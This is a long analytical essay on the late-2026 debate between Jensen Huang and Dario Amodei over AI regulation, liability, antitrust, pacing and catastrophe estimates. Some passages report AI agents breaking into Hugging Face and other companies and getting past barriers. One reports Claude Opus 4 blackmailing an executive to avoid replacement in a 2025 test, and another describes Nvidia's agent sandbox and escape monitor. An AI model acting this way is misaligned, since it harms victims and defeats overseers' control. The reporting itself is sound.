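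California had gone further than Congress. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest developers of such models must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model they release. They must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, and report critical safety incidents, in most cases within 15 days. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million. New York had passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027.

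Several federal bills were pending. 鲍奕龙 lists these:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, from members of both parties, would make developers of the most advanced systems keep the ability to restrict, pause or shut them down. If a system showed signs of running out of control with catastrophic results, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown.
- A proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and others would halt work on superintelligence until federal safety-review rules are complete.
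- The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the National Security Agency plan defences against foreign theft of AI technology.
- A clause in the annual defence bill would require human review when the military uses AI weapons.

The Kill Switch Act would supply the power that Huang's remark to Klein seems to require. It is unclear which existing law would let anyone close a lab that could not contain its experiments and refused to shut down.

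The laws already in force mostly required companies to disclose information, and none required a lab to wait before training a stronger model. Amodei (2026) had called transparency laws and similar measures "not enough" in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, though he thought they had been all that was politically possible.

### An invented example

Whether markets and courts make a lab careful depends on how much of the harm it causes the lab itself has to bear. The numbers here are invented and could be in billions of dollars.

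A lab could delay a new model for a few months to improve its safeguards. The delay would cost the lab 3 units and cut the chance of a 1,000-unit disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Expected harm, which is the chance of the disaster multiplied by its size, would fall from 20 units to 10. Society would therefore gain 10 units from a delay that costs the lab 3.

If the lab would bear only 5 per cent of the harm, with the rest falling on strangers, it would save 0.5 units by delaying but lose 3, so it would go ahead without delaying. The table adds two other cases.

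| What the lab would lose in a disaster | What delay saves the lab | Does it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of the harm, or 50 units | 0.5 | No |
| All of the harm, or 1,000 units | 10 | Yes |
| All of the harm by law, but the lab can pay only 100 units | 1 | No |

The 95 per cent of the cost that falls on strangers is the externality, and full liability works by making the lab pay it. A delay becomes worthwhile for the lab once it stands to lose at least 300 units, which is less than the whole bill. But a lab worth only 100 units can't be made to lose 300, because it would go bankrupt first. Liability is therefore weakest against the biggest disasters, which are the ones Amodei is worried about. A government could require labs to carry insurance, as the United States does with nuclear power plants, but that would take a new law.

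The example leaves out reputation, and including it would strengthen Huang's case. A disaster would also drive away customers, and in the first row another 250 units of lost business would be enough to make waiting worthwhile for the lab. In the third row, reputation makes no difference if the 100 units are all the lab has to lose, including future business.

It also leaves out everyone who would have benefited from the model during the delay. If patients and businesses lose more than 7 units by waiting, society loses more from the delay than the 10 units it saves. A fully liable lab would wait anyway, because it pays for all of the disaster and collects only part of the benefit. Full liability can therefore make a company too careful, as can a slowdown.

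Part of the 3-unit cost of delay is presumably business the lab loses to rivals while it waits. In a simplified version of Amodei's case for coordination, the rivals would wait too. If that reduced the cost of delay to 0.4 units, the lab would wait even if it bore only 5 per cent of the harm.

### Suing an AI lab

Current law falls short of full liability. American courts let bystanders, not just customers, sue over defective products. But strict liability, under which a seller pays even if it was careful, generally applies only to products that have been put on the market. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and the victim of such a test would probably have to prove negligence, meaning that the lab failed to take reasonable care.

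There is also some doubt about whether software counts as a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle this by treating AI systems as products under federal law. It would be a new law too, but one meant to make Huang's preferred mechanism work.

Negligence law could produce the right result in the example. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The delay costs 3 units and prevents 10 units of expected harm, so a lab that refused to wait would be negligent. But to prove it after the disaster, the victim's lawyers would have to show that a few months' work would have halved a 2 per cent risk, and nobody can estimate such figures for a real model with any confidence.

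The Hugging Face incident is the obvious test of whether liability works, but the sale of the company has made it an odd one. Nvidia bought Hugging Face for $13 billion in September, 凤凰网 reports, so Huang's company would now decide whether to sue OpenAI, a customer for its chips.

Amodei also wants to keep liability. Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that AI companies should answer for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI safety law should not protect them from being sued. He disagrees with Huang about whether liability is enough. Amodei wants regulation "in addition to" product liability, and Mowshowitz agrees because he thinks the incentives don't line up. The negligence problem is another reason to have both. If the law made labs assess the risks of each model and let outsiders check the work, a court would have a basis for judging whether a lab had taken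 reasonable care.

Karpf goes further and questions whether markets can be an alternative to regulation at all. He argues that regulations shape what markets reward, so a market with few rules for AI will reward the company that wins customers and investors fastest. He may be too pessimistic about what companies do without being required to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives an example that somewhat favours Huang. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice, an effect he compares to Adam Smith's invisible hand. But this works only for practices that job candidates can see, and a lab's internal experiments are mostly hidden from them.

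### The antitrust dispute

Amodei wrote in September that competition law makes it hard for labs to coordinate on safety without the government's support. Huang disagreed on CNBC soon after Dreamforce. According to the Russian report by Darth Sahara, he called an antitrust exemption for labs completely unnecessary and said there were already plenty of laws.

Huang explained further to Klein that it made no sense for companies to ask for regulation while also asking to be let off the antitrust and product-liability rules that already apply to them, according to 凤凰网's account, which draws on Reuters. Some American officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, had said that unnamed AI companies were seeking relief from liability. Huang's complaint is fair against any company that did so, because a lab that says its product might cause a catastrophe should not ask to be excused from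 liability for one. Amodei's published position on liability is the opposite, and his request concerns only antitrust.

The law gives Amodei some support on that narrower question. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals can usually share information about security threats and write technical standards together, but agreeing to improve their products more slowly is much riskier, because the law protects competition to make better products. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back anti-pollution equipment, and the carmakers settled.

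Good intentions may not protect AI labs from antitrust law if they agree to slow down together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because antitrust law does not allow the argument that competition itself is the problem. Amodei's argument for pacing is fairly close to the engineers' argument. Labs can ask the Justice Department in advance how it would view a joint plan, but a favourable answer would not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

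An exemption has its own dangers. Amodei gave an assurance that companies slowing down together would all keep their commercial positions, and an antitrust lawyer might see that as a description of a cartel. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Cohere, a smaller AI developer, objected to the idea of labs setting joint safety standards. Small companies have good reason to worry about rules that their largest competitors write. An exemption would have to be narrow, and someone outside the industry would have to watch how the labs used it.

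Congress could avoid the problem by setting a limit on the pace of development, because the labs would then be obeying a law and would not need an agreement among themselves. So a government that wants the industry to slow down can either let the companies coordinate or make the rule itself. Huang opposes both, which leaves each lab to decide alone, when it has the most to lose by waiting.

### Benioff's warning and the November lawsuit

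Benioff, who does business with both Nvidia and Anthropic, took a position between them. Stanciuc reports that Benioff thinks the labs can set their own pace and must be held accountable. In a walking interview with Fortune after the keynote, he declined to say whether governments should regulate AI companies. He pointed instead to product liability, comparing AI developers to carmakers, which pay when a vehicle malfunctions. The headline of Herrera's article advises the industry to regulate itself or get sued.

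This is close to Huang's view, with more emphasis on the threat. But Benioff also told Herrera that society must hold companies responsible "before people are hurt", and a lawsuit for damages normally comes afterwards. He said the AI industry should not repeat the early mistakes of the social networks, yet the big lawsuits over those networks' effects on children came more than a decade after the products had spread. He also observed that only the companies know what is going on in their labs. He concluded from this that they must hold themselves responsible, but it is also the best argument for putting outside evaluators inside them.

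Some people have since tried to use existing law before the harm happens. On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' warnings about a threat to humanity.

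The suit is a good test of whether existing laws are enough, but it is a hard one for the plaintiffs to win. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court order a company to stop an unfair practice, so a judge could in principle act before a catastrophe happens. But since 2004 a private plaintiff has had to show that it has already lost money or property because of the practice. A nonprofit suing over a future catastrophe may struggle to show that. A judge may also be reluctant to use a broadly worded consumer law to decide how fast a whole industry should develop.

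If the nonprofits won, existing law would prove far more drastic than anything Amodei has proposed, and Huang would presumably prefer a new statute. If a court ruled that existing law doesn't cover the development of a dangerous model, that would be evidence of the gap Amodei wants Congress to fill. If the court dismissed the case because these plaintiffs had lost no money, that would show much less about whether existing law is enough.

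Amodei has warned the public about his own industry more often than most chief executives, and the plaintiffs are now using such warnings against Anthropic. A company following its lawyers' advice might respond by saying less about risk. Mandatory disclosure would reduce that temptation, because a company could no longer protect itself by staying quiet.

### Amodei's second essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. He proposes five principles for federal legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

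1. *Risk assessment.* A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. It would have to disclose serious incidents, and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
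3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would have to take them in.
4. *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* The aim is to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. Labs might have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
5. *Pacing.* The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

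The second principle would let the government stop a lab's work, a power it does not clearly have now. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for using that power, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Such a process would rule out decisions like the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, whether or not he had that order in mind. The fifth principle is the most important for the argument with Huang and the least specific. It doesn't give a rate or specify who would set one.

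Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum, so that states could be stricter in most areas. That conflicts with Huang's complaint about 50 sets of rules. Huang has a point about the cost of complying with them all, but only a few companies build frontier models, and they can afford more lawyers than most companies.

Amodei answers the objection that regulation would let China catch up by saying that the United States can restrict chip exports and China's remote use of data centres, and protect its models from theft. He argues for compulsion on the ground that even if Anthropic and most of its competitors behaved perfectly, one company that did not could put the public at risk. Huang's rule does not address this risk, because it makes no provision for a company that misjudges its own product.

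#### Anthropic's voluntary steps

Anthropic also took some steps alone. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, as it promised in September. It also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) put the delay in her headline, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

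In the third step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This is nearly the opposite of Huang's release rule, since the wait restricts one internal use and, as Amodei words it, does not restrict release.

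Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the offer is so small that he is almost speechless. He had earlier compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been fairer, and he wants the car to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the take-off of recursive self-improvement and the level of capability he fears. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to twelve weeks.

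Häggström is right that the wait is short. Twelve weeks is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, and Anthropic's older models can presumably keep helping with research in the meantime. Amodei calls the wait a small first step and an experiment, so it is better judged as a test of whether a lab can apply such a rule at all. The postponed training run is probably a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic. It shows that a lab can accept a delay of a couple of months without a law or an agreement requiring it, as Huang would expect.

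Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has said that AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI law they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought that some Republicans might cooperate because they had seen the consequences of inaction.

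### How to measure a limit

On the day Amodei's essay came out, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits of their own, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Labs would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

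An agreement of this kind among competitors raises the most serious antitrust problem, so the plan would probably need either an exemption or a law behind it. It also needs a number, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

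Perplexity is easy to calculate and gives a single figure, which makes it attractive for an agreement, but it is only loosely connected to human ability. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were already worse at predicting the next token than fairly small models of the time, which were nowhere near human ability in general. The labs would therefore have to work out separately which perplexity corresponds to which danger.

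Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its agents became far more capable. It could also make a model score worse on the test text without weakening its other abilities.

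Measuring models by computing power has problems too. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 counts a model as frontier only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. On Kaplan's figures, some of the most capable models of 2026 therefore fell outside the definition in the main American law on frontier models.

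## Whether the warnings of catastrophe have a basis

Slowing AI down costs money and delays its benefits, so it makes sense only if the technology could do very serious harm. Huang accepts that AI labs have safety problems, but he thinks the forecasts of catastrophe are fiction. He said little about this at Dreamforce, where he called the fear of mass job losses complete nonsense, as 凤凰网 reported. He argued the point more fully in interviews before and after the conference.

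### From "nobody knows" to zero

Huang's language grew firmer over about ten months. In December 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that an AI doomsday was "never going to happen", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan*. But, apparently in the same interview, he did not directly answer a question about Elon Musk's estimate that AI has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity. TechSpot also reported him saying that nobody really knows how AI will affect our lives.

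By July 2026 Huang was calling the end of humanity "complete nonsense" in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). On 2 September he urged the G20 countries not to write rules around theoretical harms, The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms* reported.

At the All-In Summit on 14 September, an interviewer asked Huang how anyone could explain a 10 per cent chance of extinction to an ordinary person. According to 龙玥's transcript, Huang replied that people shouldn't say such things, because the figure is made up and researchers are irresponsible to lend it their authority. He took the safety part of Amodei's essay seriously but said its predictions about the future had no basis in science.

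In a CBS News interview released in two parts on 18 and 20 September, Huang said of 2030, "There is a 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). On 23 September Ezra Klein asked him about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who had put the chance of AI causing societal collapse at 10 to 20 per cent. Huang answered that the figure is "not grounded on science" and that the doomers' track record is "literally horrible" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

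### The list of failed predictions

Huang had described that track record at the All-In Summit. He didn't name the forecasters, but the probable sources of the best-known items on his list are easy to identify.

| As Huang told it | Probable source | What the source said |
|---|---|---|
| AI will replace radiologists within five years | Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, so stop training them |
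| AI will write 90 per cent of code within 6 to 12 months | Dario Amodei, March 2025 | 90 per cent within 3 to 6 months, and perhaps nearly all of it within 12 |
| Half of entry-level jobs will disappear within 6 to 9 months | Dario Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within one to five years |
| GPT-2 is too dangerous to release | OpenAI, February 2019 | OpenAI is holding back the full model because people might misuse it |

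Hinton's prediction about radiologists failed, and Huang is right to cite it. Hinton's five-year deadline passed in 2021 and his ten-year deadline in 2026. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. That year Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Huang says AI is now everywhere in radiology and has automated the reading of scans. But radiologists do much more than read scans, and demand for them went up.

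Hinton's forecast may also have done some damage. Any hospital that had followed his advice would now be short of radiologists. In a survey of Canadian medical students published in 2019, about a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said that AI had put them off.

Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months came due in September 2025. He was plainly wrong about the software industry as a whole, since even Google had put its own share at well over 30 per cent that spring, far short of 90. In October 2025, at the previous Dreamforce, he told Benioff that the figure was true inside Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. Huang's flat "wrong" therefore fits Amodei's date for the whole industry better than his description of the labs, which was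 fairly accurate.

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The caution looks excessive in hindsight, since GPT-2 wrote poorly by later standards.

It is an odd item for Huang to include, though, because OpenAI did not forecast a disaster. The company wasn't sure its product was safe, so it held the product back, studied it and then released it. Huang mocked this at the All-In Summit, and the next day he told the Dreamforce audience to do exactly that. He also listed Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, but it is hard to say whose warning he had in mind.

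### The dispute over jobs

Huang's version of the jobs forecast is the least accurate item on his list, because Amodei gave a range of one to five years for the loss of half of entry-level office jobs. That range runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Losses were nowhere near half when Huang spoke, which counts against the early end of the range, but the forecast could still come true by May 2030.

Huang also mentioned a forecast that half of all white-collar jobs would disappear within a year. He may have combined two statements. Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, said in 2025 that AI would replace half of America's white-collar workers, but gave no date. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, said AI would be able to automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. That deadline had not passed by September either, and automating a task does not necessarily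 eliminate a job, as radiology shows.

The early evidence on jobs was mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues, used American payroll records to compare workers in jobs that AI can do with workers in jobs it can't. Since late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 13 per cent in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same jobs saw no such fall. Yale's Budget Lab found that same year that the mix of occupations across the whole labour market was not changing unusually fast.

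Both findings can be right, because a fall among young programmers and customer-service staff is too small to show up in national totals. They make "half of jobs by now" look silly and "complete nonsense" look too strong as an answer to every worry about jobs. Huang told Klein that alarm about jobs could scare young people away from college, which would be harmful if the alarm is false. But a student choosing between programming and nursing would want to know about the 13 per cent fall.

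### From failed forecasts to zero

In most of the failures on the list, the technology improved roughly as the forecasters expected, or somewhat late, but hospitals and businesses were slow to change how they worked. Amodei made a similar point at Dreamforce about how little of AI's value businesses had captured so far.

The catastrophe he fears could start with a powerful model inside a lab, as the Hugging Face incident did on a small scale, and does not depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI. A forecaster who overestimated how quickly hospitals would buy software could still be right about what happens in the lab, so the list is weaker evidence about catastrophe than it looks.

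Even if the list fully discredited the forecasters, it would not produce a zero. Suppose a reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, meets an expert who says 10 per cent, and gives the two figures equal weight. The reader's estimate rises to 5.5 per cent. The reader then sees Huang's list and cuts the expert's weight to a tenth:

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%

If the reader stops listening to the expert, the estimate goes back to 1 per cent. Discrediting a forecaster leaves people with the estimate they would have made without the forecast, and Huang has not explained why that estimate should be zero.

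Someone who really meant 0 per cent could also never revise that estimate, however alarming the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds a person already gives to something, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Huang clearly doesn't think like that, because he told Klein that labs should close if they can't contain their experiments. He probably meant "too small to worry about". Dina observes that the labs themselves publish thresholds and risk estimates rather than using zero, as people do when they are unsure.

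Huang's claim is much easier to defend because it only covers the period to 2030, while most high estimates cover a longer one. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance of human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. If the total risk were 15 per cent and the same every year, the risk over the next four years would be about 2 per cent. It would be lower if the annual risk grows as models become more capable. So even if Huang is nearly right about 2030, that offers little reassurance about 2045.

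Extinction forecasts are also hard to judge by their record, because anyone alive to check will find that every past prediction of human extinction was wrong. They would find the same thing even if the world had been quite dangerous.

People who were calm about AI have poor records too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on ordinary political and economic questions, estimated long-term risks. They gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of performing at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. Huang has also made a poor forecast. In January 2025 he said very useful quantum computers were probably 15 to 30 years away, and two months later he invited the heads of quantum companies on stage to explain why he was wrong.

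Huang's view of regulation depends on the zero. According to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026), he wanted governments at the G20 event to address "actual and pragmatic harm" rather than hypothetical harm, and he compared AI with cars, which became safer as they advanced. Waiting for actual harm works tolerably well for cars, because a society can survive many crashes, learn from each one, and introduce rules such as compulsory seat belts. It is reckless for a harm that nobody would survive to learn from, unless the chance of that harm is negligible.

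### What the high estimates rest on

Huang is right that the 10 per cent figure is not a scientific measurement, and Hinton, who gives a high estimate himself, agrees. Hinton told CNN in August, as Scribner notes, that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess" because there isn't enough evidence to calculate a precise figure.

The numbers often describe different events, so comparing them with each other, or with Huang's zero, is not very informative. Hinton's August figure was for societal collapse, his 2024 figure was for extinction, and Musk's was for the destruction of humanity. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, which could cover many outcomes.

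Surveys collect many people's guesses instead of one person's. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 published AI researchers how likely AI was to lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5 per cent or 10 per cent depending on how the question was worded, which shows that the answers were not measurements. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4 per cent. The two groups had months to debate, but their estimates hardly converged.

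The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to do better by splitting the question into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance of each step by 2070, assuming that the ones before it had happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically at an advanced level: 65 per cent.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them: 80 per cent.
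3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but look attractive to use: 40 per cent.
4. Some of them seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage: 65 per cent.
5. This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently losing power: 40 per cent.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent. The method is useful because a critic has to say which step is wrong. Huang's engineering argument, for example, is mainly against the third step and perhaps the fifth. Halving both of those probabilities lowers the total to 1.3 per cent, and doubling both raises it to about 21 per cent. No measurement so far rules out either change. Carlsmith later raised his own total to more than 10 per cent.

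Researchers can measure how models behave in particular situations. In June 2025 Anthropic tested sixteen models from several developers in a fictional company, where each model controlled an email account. In one version, emails in the account showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. This is a proper experimental result, but the researchers had designed the situation to leave the model few other options, and nobody knows how to use that figure to estimate the probability of a real catastrophe.

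The incidents of 2026 are better evidence, because nobody staged them. OpenAI's agents broke into another company. The incidents support the claim that advanced agents can pursue goals their makers didn't intend and get past barriers while doing so, which is roughly the third of Carlsmith's steps. They are much weaker evidence that such a failure could grow until people couldn't reverse it, and that part of the case still rests on argument.

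The danger seems to have become easier to demonstrate, but its probability is still a matter of judgement, so neither an estimate of 10 per cent nor one of zero is a measurement. Amodei's proposal doesn't depend on the higher figure. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, even a 1 per cent chance could justify a delay of a year or two, provided the delay reduced the risk.

### The researchers who left

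Some of September's starkest warnings came from people who had recently worked at AI labs. Jacob Coxon, who had helped train frontier models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, warned that AI could cause human extinction within ten years. 凤凰网 reports that Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, issued a similar warning days later. Chughtai said he had seen AI advance far faster than expected while work on alignment fell well behind. He called for a controlled pace, more openness from the labs, and coordination to avoid a destructive race.

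In the All-In transcript, Huang says that Coxon showed great courage, that a company must take any such report seriously, and that nobody outside knows exactly what Coxon saw. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) also reports that he praised Coxon's courage but objected to the panic. Huang guessed that the labs were having difficulty turning from research institutes into engineering organisations, and that Coxon had mixed several concerns together.

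It is reasonable to distinguish between what researchers have seen and what they predict. Researchers can report from experience that "the controls at my company were poor" or "alignment work is behind," but inside knowledge helps much less with a forecast such as "humanity may be extinct in ten years." Coxon and Chughtai know how fast the models were improving and what the labs did about it, but, like Huang, they have not observed an extinction.

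People who resign in alarm are also an unrepresentative sample, because colleagues who aren't worried stay and don't make news. But more than 1,000 AI workers signed a petition, so the worry went well beyond the two who resigned. Huang suspects that those spreading fear "must be doing it for ulterior reasons," but that explanation fits these two poorly, because they left some of the best-paid jobs in the industry.

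Yann LeCun is the best-known scientist who disputes these warnings. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and he has mocked such warnings for years. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, he pointed out that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop having babies. Amodei was then OpenAI's research director and later left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude for most of a spying campaign. LeCun replied that people who wanted to capture the regulators were scaring everyone with dubious studies.

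Huang charges that the same people keep raising false alarms. GPT-2, which OpenAI initially held back, supports that charge. Anthropic took much the same precaution with Claude Mythos Preview, but that case supports the charge less well. The model's hacking ability really had jumped, so holding it back looks far more sensible than holding back GPT-2.

LeCun also argues that language models are the wrong design for human-level intelligence. In 2024 he said researchers should find a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat before worrying about controlling superhuman machines. That argument has been harder to make since AI agents began breaking into companies. Huang can't use it in any case, because when the All-In hosts suggested that *artificial general intelligence*, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, had arrived, he said he thought so too. He added that superintelligence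 already exists in narrow fields such as driving. Since he can't argue that very capable AI is far away, he has to make the harder argument that it is safe.

### Whether Huang changed his mind

Dina thinks Huang's position hardened. In Dina's account, Huang said in August that labs should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, but by 18 September he wanted the industry to go as fast as it could whatever anyone else did. Dina calls these positions opposites.

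The August date is almost certainly a mistake. Dina's own article connects the remark with the All-In Summit, which took place on 14 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*, reported it the next morning, and it appears in the transcript, where Huang says that labs can voluntarily pause or slow down if they feel their company is out of control. The two statements were therefore four days apart, with Dreamforce between them. Huang may have changed his mind in that time, but this is a less natural explanation than it would be over several weeks.

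It is simpler to read Huang as applying one rule throughout: go at full speed unless you have lost control, and if you have, stop. At the All-In Summit, in an answer about Amodei's essay, he stressed the exception and brought up Coxon's concerns himself. At Dreamforce he stated both parts of the rule. On CBS he stressed speed but kept the exception, saying, according to Hong, "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." Five days after the first CBS excerpt, he gave Klein the most drastic version of the exception, the remark about shutting down the labs. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) also quotes that remark.

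Huang did sound more certain about the risk than before. He first called the warnings "not grounded in science", a criticism of other people's evidence that he could make without knowing the true probability. He then put the risk at "0%", a forecast that needs the kind of evidence he had just accused the doomers of lacking. Accounts also differ on how strongly he had dismissed the risk by 14 September. Dina says he did not adopt President Trump's word "hoax", while 龙玥's article says he afterwards praised Trump for seeing through the hoax.

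Huang's company acts as if the smaller risks are real. On 28 September Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, which is meant to keep AI agents within the limits their users set. Its OpenShell component runs agents in isolated environments with restricted access to files, networks and passwords. Another component, Sentry, monitors agents from separate Nvidia hardware, and the company says it can stop one within milliseconds of an escape attempt. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, said that "from what we know" the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if labs had used it early in their testing. Nobody has tested that claim, but it fits Huang's consistent view that agents do get loose and engineers can stop them.

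Huang's rule doesn't fit quite so well with his estimate of zero risk. He had called it unlikely that a lab would be unable to contain its experiments, which still leaves some chance of it. The risk of catastrophe then depends on whether somebody would shut that lab down in time. Huang can put the risk close to zero only if he is confident that somebody would, but he opposes the new laws that would make someone responsible for doing it.

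## The gains from speed and the interests on each side

Anyone who wants AI companies to slow down has to consider what people would lose from the delay. Amodei concedes in his essay that the losses could include lives, and Huang thinks they would include a good deal of economic growth. Neither man is neutral, since Huang's company sells the chips that AI runs on and Amodei's company was preparing to sell its shares to the public.

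### Huang's industrial revolution

The headline of Moore's (2026) article on the Dreamforce exchange, *'We're going through a new industrial revolution'*, fits Huang's view of AI well. He has compared AI to the industrial revolution for years. When Nvidia published its results in May 2024, he said that "the next industrial revolution has begun" and described data centres as factories that produce artificial intelligence.

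Huang expects the benefits to spread well beyond Nvidia. 황세웅 (2026), in *젠슨 황, 트럼프와 공개 통화*, reports that Huang sees growing demand for AI drawing investment into memory chips, networks, data centres, power grids and construction. Huang also expects companies that use AI to grow. "Whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people," he told reporters in Paris in June 2025, according to Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*. At Dreamforce he extended this argument to software. 정 reports that Huang thinks businesses will use more software, although some investors expected AI to replace it.

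"Whenever" is too strong, because a company that doubles each worker's output needs the same number of workers only if it can sell twice as much. But the productivity gains are real. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that those given an AI assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, with the least experienced gaining the most.

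That assistant ran on a model from the GPT-3 family, which is now very old. The workers became more productive because their employer started using an existing model. Most of the gains Huang describes come from using AI in this way, so they support developing stronger models quickly only where existing ones aren't good enough.

The same distinction applies to computing power. Developers need chips both to train new models and to run finished ones for customers. A limit on capabilities would mostly reduce demand for training chips. According to 虎嗅网, Huang said at Dreamforce that he sees no upper limit to investment in computing once AI has raised productivity. If he is right, much of that investment would go ahead during a slowdown.

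### The value businesses have yet to collect

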